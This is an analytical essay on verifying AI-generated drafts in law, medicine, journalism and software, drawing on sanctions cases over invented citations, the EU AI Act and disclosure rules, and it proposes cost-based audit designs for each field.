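Disclosure rules for lawyers vary by court. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes local rules as part of a trend towards mandatory transparency. But a judge who knows that a lawyer used AI still doesn't know whether the lawyer checked the output. In *Dorsey v Jones* (2025), the Delaware Court of Chancery therefore asked for confirmation that a person had reviewed any AI-written text, that the citations were accurate and that each authority supported the point. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, describes another that required a plaintiff to name the AI tool and highlight the passages it wrote. The highlighting shows the judge which passages to check, but both orders depend on people reporting truthfully.

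Audit keeps better records of review than the other fields in the table. Auditing Standard 1215 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board requires the file to show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and the dates. An inspector can use the file to find the reviewer and ask how she checked a figure. The record can't show that she would have noticed an error, but it makes it harder for anyone to say they thought somebody else had checked.

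Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets clinicians use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health facilities to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. Neither law requires clinicians to keep the first AI draft, as California now requires police to do.

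### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also says overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably not enough, since flawed advice still misled the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and normally to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

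None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Even then, many drafting tools will fall outside the high-risk category. The list of high-risk uses includes software that helps judges research the law, but not software that helps lawyers write briefs.

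Article 50(4) requires publishers to disclose that AI generated a text if it is published to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has been through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception is sensible because a reader gains little from a label on text that an editor has checked properly. But Article 50(4) doesn't set a standard for the review or require a record of it, so a publisher can avoid the label with a quick skim. The California law on patient messages has the same weakness.

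Drawing on their newsroom interviews, Yu and colleagues argue that human approval is not enough evidence of editorial control. An editor can approve an accurate article without knowing that the reporter's AI tool missed an important source. The problem is simpler when AI rewrites an approved article, because the editor may never read the new versions. A cautious publisher would label those versions.

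The rules leave a larger gap when a doctor uses her own chatbot at work. Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker gives it. The maker of a general chatbot usually doesn't offer it for diagnosis, so it falls outside the device rules and the high-risk duties that depend on them. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can become responsible for the maker's duties. That might apply to a hospital that set up a chatbot to diagnose patients, but a regulator seems unlikely to use it against a doctor who typed some symptoms into her phone.

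American law has a similar gap. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The trials of AI advice suggest that clinicians who can review a recommendation won't necessarily notice when it is wrong.

The doctor remains liable for what she does with the chatbot's answer, but no device regulator has tested the chatbot for that use, and the hospital may not know she used it. This is probably common, judging by the Romanian hospital survey.

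### When several lawyers sign

In January 2025, a jury awarded $24 million against the Chicago Housing Authority because lead paint had harmed two children. The Circuit Court of Cook County's order in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) describes how the authority's lawyers at Goldberg Segalla cited an invented case, *Mack v. Anderson*, when they challenged the verdict. Danielle Malaty, a partner, had used ChatGPT for research and drafting. The motion called *Mack* a Supreme Court decision but cited it to a volume of appellate court decisions, so a careful reader could have noticed a problem without searching a database.

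Malaty knew that three other partners would review her work. One was Larry Mason, the lead counsel. He relied on a colleague from the firm's appellate group and read the final draft mainly for typos and factual accuracy. He told the court that nobody expected him to "cite check over 58 cases". His assistant filed documents for him using a template with his electronic signature.

The lawyer who added the citation and the lawyer who signed the document each relied on other people to check it. If four lawyers had each checked the citations independently and caught 80% of the bad ones, fewer than two in 1,000 bad citations would have got through (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). Four reviewers don't provide that protection if each leaves the citations to someone else.

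Mason also said he had no reason to suspect an invented case because the firm banned AI. But according to the firm's letter, a policy that prohibited AI without prior approval ended on March 12, 2025. The next policy allowed AI if the lawyer meticulously reviewed the output. The firm filed the motion five days after the earlier policy ended.

At the hearing, Mason insisted that only one case was at issue. The other side then identified 14 places where the motion cited cases that did not support its points, along with errors in two earlier filings. Judge Thomas Cushing thought the most serious part was the lawyers' conduct after they had time to find and disclose the errors. He ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. Malaty, whom the firm had fired, argued that the Illinois rule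 didn't allow sanctions against her because she hadn't signed.

The lawyers in a Kansas patent case had divided the work in much the same way. One used ChatGPT and never checked the citations, and his partners signed the brief without reading it. National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* adds that an associate read the brief and made a few changes, but nobody had assigned them to check the citations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed had violated Rule 11, though it released one from further sanctions.

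In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi issued a sanctions order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* after both sides in a dispute over legal fees cited invented cases. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer who sponsored that lawyer's appearance in the court. Both out-of-state lawyers had used AI without checking its output. The local lawyers didn't know about the AI, but their signatures were on the briefs.

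One local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, had discussed the drafts with her co-counsel but had not checked the citations. The other, Mark McClinton, had previously let his co-counsel add his signature to documents he hadn't read. He didn't know these briefs were being filed, and he didn't read them when the court's automatic notice arrived. Judge Sharion Aycock fined each local lawyer $1,000 and removed both from the case. She fined the drafters $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from appearing in new cases in her district for two years.

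The clients also suffered. The judge had already cancelled the March trial, and now both sides had 60 days to find new lawyers. The plaintiff risked losing his case unless he found a new lawyer or chose to represent himself.

Other courts have treated local lawyers differently. In *Couvrette*, the Oregon case with the alleged coverup, the judge ordered local counsel to pay $14,205.66, or 15% of the other side's costs and fees, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Keckley (2026) reports a more lenient November 2026 ruling by a Delaware federal magistrate judge, who found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-invented authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

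The Delaware result seems fair to a lawyer who had little chance to check. McClinton, by contrast, had agreed to an arrangement in which he didn't read what he signed. But if courts routinely excuse local counsel who receive a brief late, the lawyers sending it have less reason to send it early. A local lawyer without time to check can still ask for an extension or decline to sign, although either could harm the client.

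### Do penalties keep people checking?

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that sanctions sustain verification in law and patient safety sustains it in medicine. The argument starts with a simple condition for when inspection is worth the cost:

*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*

Here *g* is how reliably inspection separates careful human work from low-effort AI output, Δ*q* is the value of telling them apart, and *c* is the cost of inspecting one item. Penalties make the result of a check matter more, so a costly check can still be worthwhile. Cao's model is about detecting whether real human learning went into the work rather than finding errors, but its reasoning about costs applies to both.

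Suppose a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each of 58 citations and values her time at $300 an hour. Checking them all costs about $2,900. If skipping the check could cost $59,500, the total in the Chicago case, checking saves money on average when the chance of being caught with a bad citation exceeds about 5%. If the only penalty were a $2,500 fine, checking would cost more than getting caught. Damage to her reputation or a ban from the court can make skipping the check cost much more.

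The fine is also hard to predict. Malaty had to pay $10 in another Illinois case for a motion with about twelve invalid citations. *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* (Konnath, 2026) reports that an Indiana judge reduced a recommended sanction from $7,500 to $2,000.

Cao says that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs before filing, but Cao's evidence is a 2023 sanctions decision and a 2023 order requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI, which show what courts did rather than how lawyers responded. Kathleen Wilson, one of the drafters in *Withers*, apologised at a hearing on January 20, 2026. Two months later she submitted two filings with invented authorities in a bankruptcy case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a decision about a lawyer, Rajan, who couldn't explain why he hadn't verified his citations. He asked for a penalty of only $950 because he had already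 paid more than $73,000 in sanctions.

These repeat offenders show that penalties don't work on everyone. They are weak evidence about the average lawyer, because a lawyer who read about *Flycatcher* and started opening every cited case wouldn't appear in a sanctions decision. Ridgeway checked every citation in her side's filings after the court threatened sanctions, so the threat probably has some effect. It would have more if lawyers expected someone to notice false citations. In *Withers*, the judge found the invented cases herself. In another case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight problems with the authorities in a motion, while the opponent had flagged one false quotation.

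The evidence for medicine is no better. Cao cites three studies of AI-written clinical documents in which a clinician's review remained part of the workflow, but keeping that step doesn't show how well doctors carry it out. Surveys suggest that much AI output goes unchecked, and the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages missed most of the planted errors.

Doctors have a good reason to check because they care about their patients' safety, but they may not find out that their checking is poor. If a doctor signs a letter that omits an allergy, the patient may be harmed months later in another hospital, and the doctor may never hear about it. A lawyer who cites an invented case, by contrast, can expect an angry response from the judge.

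### Blame without the time or power to check

Critics object that a sign-off can put the blame on someone who had no real chance to prevent the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a doctor receives 40 AI drafts a day and needs two minutes to check each one, or 80 minutes in total. If her hospital schedules only 20 minutes for this, it has effectively decided that she will skim the drafts, even if its policy tells her to read every word.

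The objection is weaker when the signer could have acted differently. Mason had a team of partners and an extension of time. The Kansas lawyer who used ChatGPT was under personal stress, but he never asked the court for more time or his colleagues for help.

Mondaq's *More Than A Fine* (2026) describes the harder case of Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer in North Carolina who accidentally saved a new file over his brief while handling several deadlines. He said he panicked and used AI to rewrite it. The judge publicly reprimanded him, partly for his lack of candour, and he lost his job. His boss sent staff a memo about professional conduct and honesty. They may have needed the reminder, but it wouldn't help another lawyer with too many deadlines.

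Journalists can lack control even when they have plenty of time. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, divide editorial authority into the right to decide what to publish, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the result. They argue that AI tools can shift editorial judgement to the model or its supplier while making responsibility harder to assign. If a tool has chosen which sources a journalist sees, she is responsible for a selection she didn't fully make.

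Still, dropping the sign-off would leave readers, patients and clients with nobody to hold to account. It's better to make sure the signer can refuse. Employers need to allow enough time for the check and let her delay a document without being punished. They should also tell her which parts AI wrote, since neither Mason nor the local lawyers in *Withers* knew that a colleague had used it. An assistant shouldn't be able to apply her signature from a template, because the document could then go out without her checking it.

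Bans and policies do little by themselves. The other drafter in *Withers*, Kathryn Williams, was a partner in a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify AI output. She ignored the policy, and Aycock treated that as evidence of bad faith. A policy can make it easier to blame the individual without preventing the error. A ban can push people towards private tools. A journalist at a public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that she might use her own AI at work because the approved one didn't meet all her needs.

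A better record would make the policy more effective. After the court's order, Ridgeway submitted a chart that analysed every citation in her side's filings. If her team had made the same chart before filing, with the name of the person who opened each case, they would have found the invented ones in time to remove them. The chart would also have shown whether the signer had skipped the check or had not been given enough time for it.

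Courts don't agree on how much of the penalty the employer should bear. In the Chicago case, the firm paid about five times as much as its lead counsel. But a Delaware judge ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and chose not to penalise his firm (Krebs, 2026, *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*). If a firm sets the deadlines and chooses the tools, fining only the lawyer gives it less reason to change either.

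Suppliers often bear even less of the cost. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, will let people claim compensation for injuries caused by defective software without proving that its maker was negligent. A patient harmed by a wrong dose might be able to claim under it, but the tenant could not if she lost her case over an invented citation, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

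## Designing oversight for a particular field

Professional rules rarely specify how to check AI output, so each hospital, law firm or newsroom has to design its own checks and has limited hours to carry them out. Copying another organisation's procedure can waste those hours. A doctor who checked by searching databases, as a lawyer would, could confirm every drug name in the discharge letter and still miss the two falls.

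### Eight features that should change the design

| Question about the task | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does an authoritative reference exist? | Look up each claim | Have the checker write her own answer before she reads the AI's |
| Are inventions more common than omissions? | Start from the draft and trace each statement to a source | Start from the record and list what the draft must contain |
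| Do errors show up quickly? | Count the failures and learn from them | Plant errors to find out what the checkers miss |
| Can someone undo the result? | Release it to a few people first and fix what goes wrong | Finish the check before release |
| Does the user bear the harm? | Let her decide how much to check | Set a minimum check, and give the person at risk a way to object |
| Will somebody else check it properly? | Tell them what the first checker covered | Add a second checker for the worst errors |
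| Is there time to read everything? | Read everything | Test everything automatically, then read the risky items and a random sample |
| May the data leave the organisation? | Choose the most accurate tool | Run a tool on the organisation's own computers, or check by hand |

A team should look at its own drafts before deciding which errors to check for, because even similar documents can contain different kinds of errors, and reviewers who look only for omissions will miss invented details. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. When a summary was inaccurate, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented details. But *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found many invented details in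 summaries by an older GPT model, including 11 about follow-up care and seven about when the patient should come back.

The person at risk often has no way to question the AI. A defence lawyer told Yu and colleagues that lawyers could once cross-examine an expert who predicted that a defendant would reoffend, but they can't cross-examine a risk score. A sensible design gives the person at risk the name of somebody who can explain the result and change it.

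Limits on sharing data can also affect accuracy. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), a Seoul hospital built its own small model because sending records to an outside company could breach data security policies. The Dutch hospital in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* used GPT-4o through its record system, under contracts that barred outside staff from reading the data. A hospital that can't get such terms may have to accept a weaker model and check its output more.

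### Why the task matters more than the profession

Suppose the hospital also uses AI to write a leaflet about pneumonia with a list of references. The writer can look up each reference in PubMed, the likely errors are invented or misdescribed papers, and the list contains no patient data. A librarian could check it as well as a doctor could, and the check could wait a week. In all these ways the list is far more like a court brief than a clinical note, although doctors are responsible for both the leaflet and the note.

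A lawyer who uses AI to write up a client meeting has the same problem as a doctor who uses it to write up a patient visit. The draft may leave out an important remark, and she can't look it up in a database because only she and the client were in the room. Like the doctor, she should list the main points before opening the draft.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that whether AI drafts save time depends on the task, even when the people and the tool stay the same. At a Kyoto hospital, 17 eye doctors wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six invented patients. Eight of them edited AI drafts, and nine wrote from templates. The AI group took about 59 seconds less per summary but 53 seconds more per referral, though either difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest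 that referrals vary more from doctor to doctor, so a draft from a rigid template needs more rewriting.

A lawyer can easily overlook a change of task. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, describes one who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then asks it to draft arguments from many long ones. Her good experience with the summaries is very weak evidence that the tool will draft arguments well. Similarly, a tool tuned to one state's law may fail in another state. An organisation should therefore approve a tool for a named task, not for lawyers in general.

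### How many errors escape, and when a check pays

A simple formula estimates how many errors remain after checking:

escaped errors = items × error rate × (1 − share checked × detection rate)

Suppose a hospital unit produces 200 AI-drafted letters a month and 10 of them (5%) contain a serious error. Doctors check 70% of the letters and catch 70% of the errors in those. On average, they catch 4.9 errors (10 × 0.7 × 0.7) and miss 5.1. If they checked every letter and still caught 70% of the errors, they would miss 3.

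Doctors might check less well when they have to check every letter. If they get no extra time, they have to read each letter faster, and once their detection rate falls below 49%, checking everything lets more errors through than checking 70% properly. The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly across the letters. If doctors can tell which letters are risky and the 70% they check contain nine of the ten errors, 3.7 errors escape on average.

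The detection rate is the hardest number to guess. *For the record* cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which suggests reviewers removed nearly nine-tenths of them. But the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages caught no more than about a third of the planted errors. Speech recognition tends to leave odd words that stand out, whereas a language model's mistakes read smoothly, so the assumed 70% detection rate may be too high.

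A second formula shows whether a check is worth making:

error rate × detection rate × cost of an error > cost of the check

The average loss that checking one item prevents is the error rate times the share of errors the check catches times the average cost of an error. If a check takes two minutes and a doctor's time costs $3 a minute, the check costs $6. If 5% of items contain an error and the check catches 70% of errors, checking is worthwhile when an average error costs more than about $171 (6 ÷ 0.035). A missed allergy can cost far more than that, while a clumsy sentence costs almost nothing, so the doctor should spend the two minutes checking allergies rather than wording.

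Any estimate of the harm from an error has to include everyone's losses. A lawyer who counts only her own likely fine will check less than her client would want. A doctor who counts only her own losses leaves out even more, since the patient bears most of the harm. Checkers can also make a good draft worse, as the physicians overseeing Google's interviewing system often did, and this reduces the value of checking.

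A lawyer who finds AI output too costly to check has five options, according to Williams. She can decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts she can verify, verify everything despite the cost, or verify what she can and accept the risk on the rest. Some of these options may still leave her liable.

Williams also points out that calibrated reliance requires knowing how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. Studies of legal AI have measured only the failure rate, and only for particular tools at one point in time. A lawyer who uses these formulas today has to assume values for at least two of the three.

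### Can checking cancel the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that efficiency gains from AI in legal work bring a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. His reasoning is that AI tools generate statements without determining whether they are true, and don't show how they reached them. Because lawyers have strict duties of honesty and accuracy, they therefore have to verify everything. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and adds that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, the argument also applies to automatic checkers, because they may have the same two flaws.

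*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of lawyers' time. It argues that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and that editing a mediocre draft is quicker than starting from nothing. It also claims that many litigators never read the cases they cite. If that is true, checking AI output seems to take a lot of extra time partly because those litigators weren't checking their cases before.

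A lawyer who answered in the comments pointed out that a search for an invented case has no clear stopping point. A lawyer can find a real case from a textbook and start reading, but may try several databases before giving up on one that doesn't exist.

The dispute depends on how much of the checking is extra work. Suppose an AI draft saves a lawyer four hours and cites 30 cases, each of which takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all takes five hours, so she seems to lose an hour. But if she would have read 20 of those cases for a brief of her own, only ten are extra, and she gains two hours and 20 minutes. If the tool cites 45 cases instead, the 25 extra ones take more than four hours to check, and she no longer saves time. She could also reduce the checking by cutting citations she doesn't need.

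Yuvaraj's paradox is better treated as a warning than as a law, because the argument gives no reason why the two amounts of time must be equal. Medicine at least has some measurements. In the study by Song and colleagues, six emergency doctors took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a discharge note by hand and 32 seconds to review and edit an AI draft. They wrote their own notes first and edited drafts for the same 50 cases after only an hour's break, so familiarity may explain part of the saving. In a simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft from an AI scribe.

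The Kyoto doctors did not clearly save time, but independent raters gave their edited summaries 7.8 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for those written by hand, and their edited referrals 8.0, compared with 6.8. The difference for summaries could be due to chance. A hospital might still want the tool for the quality of its documents. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a review of the research, suggests that studies need to report omissions, corrections and editing time much better before they can guide practice. Anyone introducing a tool should first measure how long the work takes without it.

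### Three designs

The numbers in these designs are assumptions, including the thresholds. An organisation should replace them with its own as soon as it has some.

| | Discharge letters | Court brief | Code team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The doctor who treated the patient | A lawyer who did not draft the brief, then the signer | Automatic tests for every change, plus a named engineer for risky ones |
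| What | Drugs, allergies, diagnoses, results, follow-up, and anything the chart lacks | Every citation and quotation, and decisions that favour the other side | Payments, access rights and anything that deletes data |
| When | On the day of discharge, before the letter goes out | After the last edit and before filing | Before the change joins the product, then during a gradual release |
| Tool | The chart beside the draft, on a system the hospital has approved for patient data | A case database and citator, with an AI checker for a first pass | The test suite, an AI reviewer and a quick way to reverse a change |
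| Log | First draft, signed letter, minutes spent, and each error by type and severity | For each citation, the supporting passage, who opened it and when | Who or what reviewed each change, and which change caused each later defect |
| Quarterly test | 30 planted errors in copies of old letters, half of them omissions | 20 planted faults in a copy of an old public brief | 30 past defects put back into risky parts of a copy of the code |
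| Tighten if | Doctors find fewer than 16 | The checker misses any invented case or false quotation, or more than two of eight misstated rulings | Tests and engineers together find fewer than 20 |
| Stop if | Five of 30 audited drafts contain a serious error, or the supplier changes the model and nobody has repeated the test | An invented case reaches a court | A change that skipped human review destroys data or exposes customers' records |

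### Discharge letters

Checking every letter is worth the time here. Checking the 60 letters that doctors currently skip would take two hours a month, at two minutes each, and would catch 2.1 more errors, or about one for each hour of checking. The family doctor who receives the letter can't be relied on to notice an error, and the patient may have taken the wrong tablet before anyone does.

The log can follow an existing form. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents, has the treating physician record each error under headings such as factual errors, omissions, hallucinations and contradictions. Taylor and colleagues added a rating from 0 to 5 for the harm an error could do if nobody corrected it. Their physicians assessed 356 of 7,545 notes, or about 5%. Auditing 30 of the 600 letters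 this unit produces each quarter would cover the same share, and a doctor from another unit should choose the letters at random.

If the true error rate is 5%, 30 audited drafts would include five or more bad ones less than 2% of the time, so finding that many is a good reason to stop and investigate. The limit of 16 planted errors works the same way, because doctors who really catch 70% would find fewer than 16 of 30 less than 2% of the time.

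The test is much worse at detecting a moderate decline. If the detection rate had slipped to 50%, doctors would still find 16 or more about 43% of the time. The hospital should check the yearly total as well as each quarter's results. When the yearly total is poor, a second person can check drugs and allergies until it recovers.

A sudden rise in the share of letters that doctors sign unchanged should also prompt a test. Williams warns that a high acceptance rate can come from either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

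### A court brief

If a draft brief has 40 citations and four of them (10%) are faulty, a lawyer who catches 90% of faults would still miss at least one in about a third of such briefs. A second lawyer who opened every case independently and did equally well would cut that to about one brief in 25. At ten minutes a citation, the second check would take nearly seven hours. A firm that can't do this for the whole brief could at least repeat the check for the cases that decide the outcome.

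An AI checker can do some of this checking sooner. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) put known faults into excerpts from real appeal briefs written before 2022, added some AI-written summaries of cases, and gave AI systems search tools to find the faults. The best system, running on GPT-5, caught 84.4% overall. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its overall scores imply that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. It can help a reviewer decide which cases to open first, but the reviewer should still open the others.

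Citation checkers won't find a case that the draft should have cited but didn't. Williams mentions a New York judge who considers it a major problem when AI filings ignore binding appellate decisions. The checking lawyer should therefore run her own short search on the main legal question before reading the draft.

How many misses the firm should tolerate depends on the type of fault. If reviewers miss even one planted fabrication, somebody skipped a step, but whether a ruling is misstated can be a matter of judgement. The limits could be looser for an exploratory memo that stays inside the firm than for a brief. The firm should also repeat the test when its supplier changes the tool or the relevant law changes, without waiting for the end of the quarter.

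Williams objects to making each firm do its own testing because the results would be small-scale and impossible to compare, and the work would fall on those least able to do it, such as legal aid offices. Williams wants shared benchmarks and a ready-made test kit that people can run on their own documents. These would help a lot in measuring the tool's error rate, but they wouldn't measure how many faults a lawyer herself misses, so she would still need a test of her own. A bar association could supply an answer key and a faulty brief, based on an old public filing to avoid exposing any client's secrets. The test would take her an afternoon.

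### A code team

If 4% of 600 AI-written changes a month contain a defect that matters, and automatic tests catch half of those 24 defects, 12 remain. If engineers then review the riskiest quarter of the changes, which contains half of the remaining defects, and catch 60% of those, 8.4 defects a month are left.

If the engineers reviewed everything, 4.8 defects would remain. At 20 minutes each, the extra 450 reviews would take 150 hours and catch 3.6 defects, or about 42 hours per defect. The same calculation for discharge letters gave about one hour. Forty-two hours is far too long to catch a misplaced button, because users will complain and an engineer can reverse the change in minutes, but it could be well worth it to catch a change that deletes customers' files.

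The team should therefore sort changes by whether it can undo them. It can release a reversible change to 1% of users, watch for failures and then continue the rollout. An engineer reviews any irreversible change before release, however small it looks. The quarterly test covers only the risky parts and uses 30 defects that the team has had before. Tests and engineers together should catch about 80% of them, or 24. If their true catch rate is 80%, they would catch fewer than 20 less than 3% of the time.

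A newsroom that turns one article into many versions has a similar amount of output but can undo much less. It can correct a web page, but not everyone who read the first version will see the correction, and an accusation against a named person may harm them within an hour. An editor should read every version that makes an accusation before it is published. The automatic check for essential facts and a random sample are probably enough for versions of the weather forecast.

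### Will better models make checking unnecessary?

In a study by Song and colleagues, three emergency physicians rated notes without knowing who or what had written them. Unedited AI drafts scored 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.38 for drafts that doctors had edited and 4.20 for notes written by hand. The three kinds of note ranked in the same order for completeness. An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented detail, and the doctors' handwritten notes had left out the same items 58% of the time. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* also reports that reviewers preferred an AI's one-line summaries to physicians' on accuracy and completeness.

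The advantage over edited notes is small and may not be real. Each rater saw the same AI draft six times, and when the researchers counted only the first viewing, correctness and completeness no longer differed clearly. The draft's only fabrication was also serious, recording a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors removed this error, but the least experienced left it in. In Kyoto, with a different tool and longer documents, the unedited drafts received the lowest overall ratings.

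Models haven't improved steadily at everything. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were false fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better. But the newer models in the test also cited more cases per document, and cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, which take longer to verify. If a model's error rate halves while people use it to produce three times as much, the number of errors rises by half.

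The objection is right about some tasks. A check becomes less valuable as the error rate falls, and for a routine email it may already be worth almost nothing. If an error costs $20,000 on average, a $6 check that catches 70% of errors is worth its cost until the error rate falls to about one in 2,300 letters. If reviewers become less alert as errors become rarer and catch only 35%, the check stops being worth its cost at about one in 1,200, even though a larger share of errors is getting through.

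The hospital would also have to show that its error rate was that low. By the 3/*n* rule for error-free samples, someone would have to check about 7,000 letters carefully and find no serious errors. At 200 letters a month, this unit would need nearly three years, and its supplier would probably replace the model before then. Several hospitals with the same tool could reach that number sooner by pooling their audits. The audits would still miss errors that a reviewer can't find by comparing the letter with the chart, such as the omission of the two falls.
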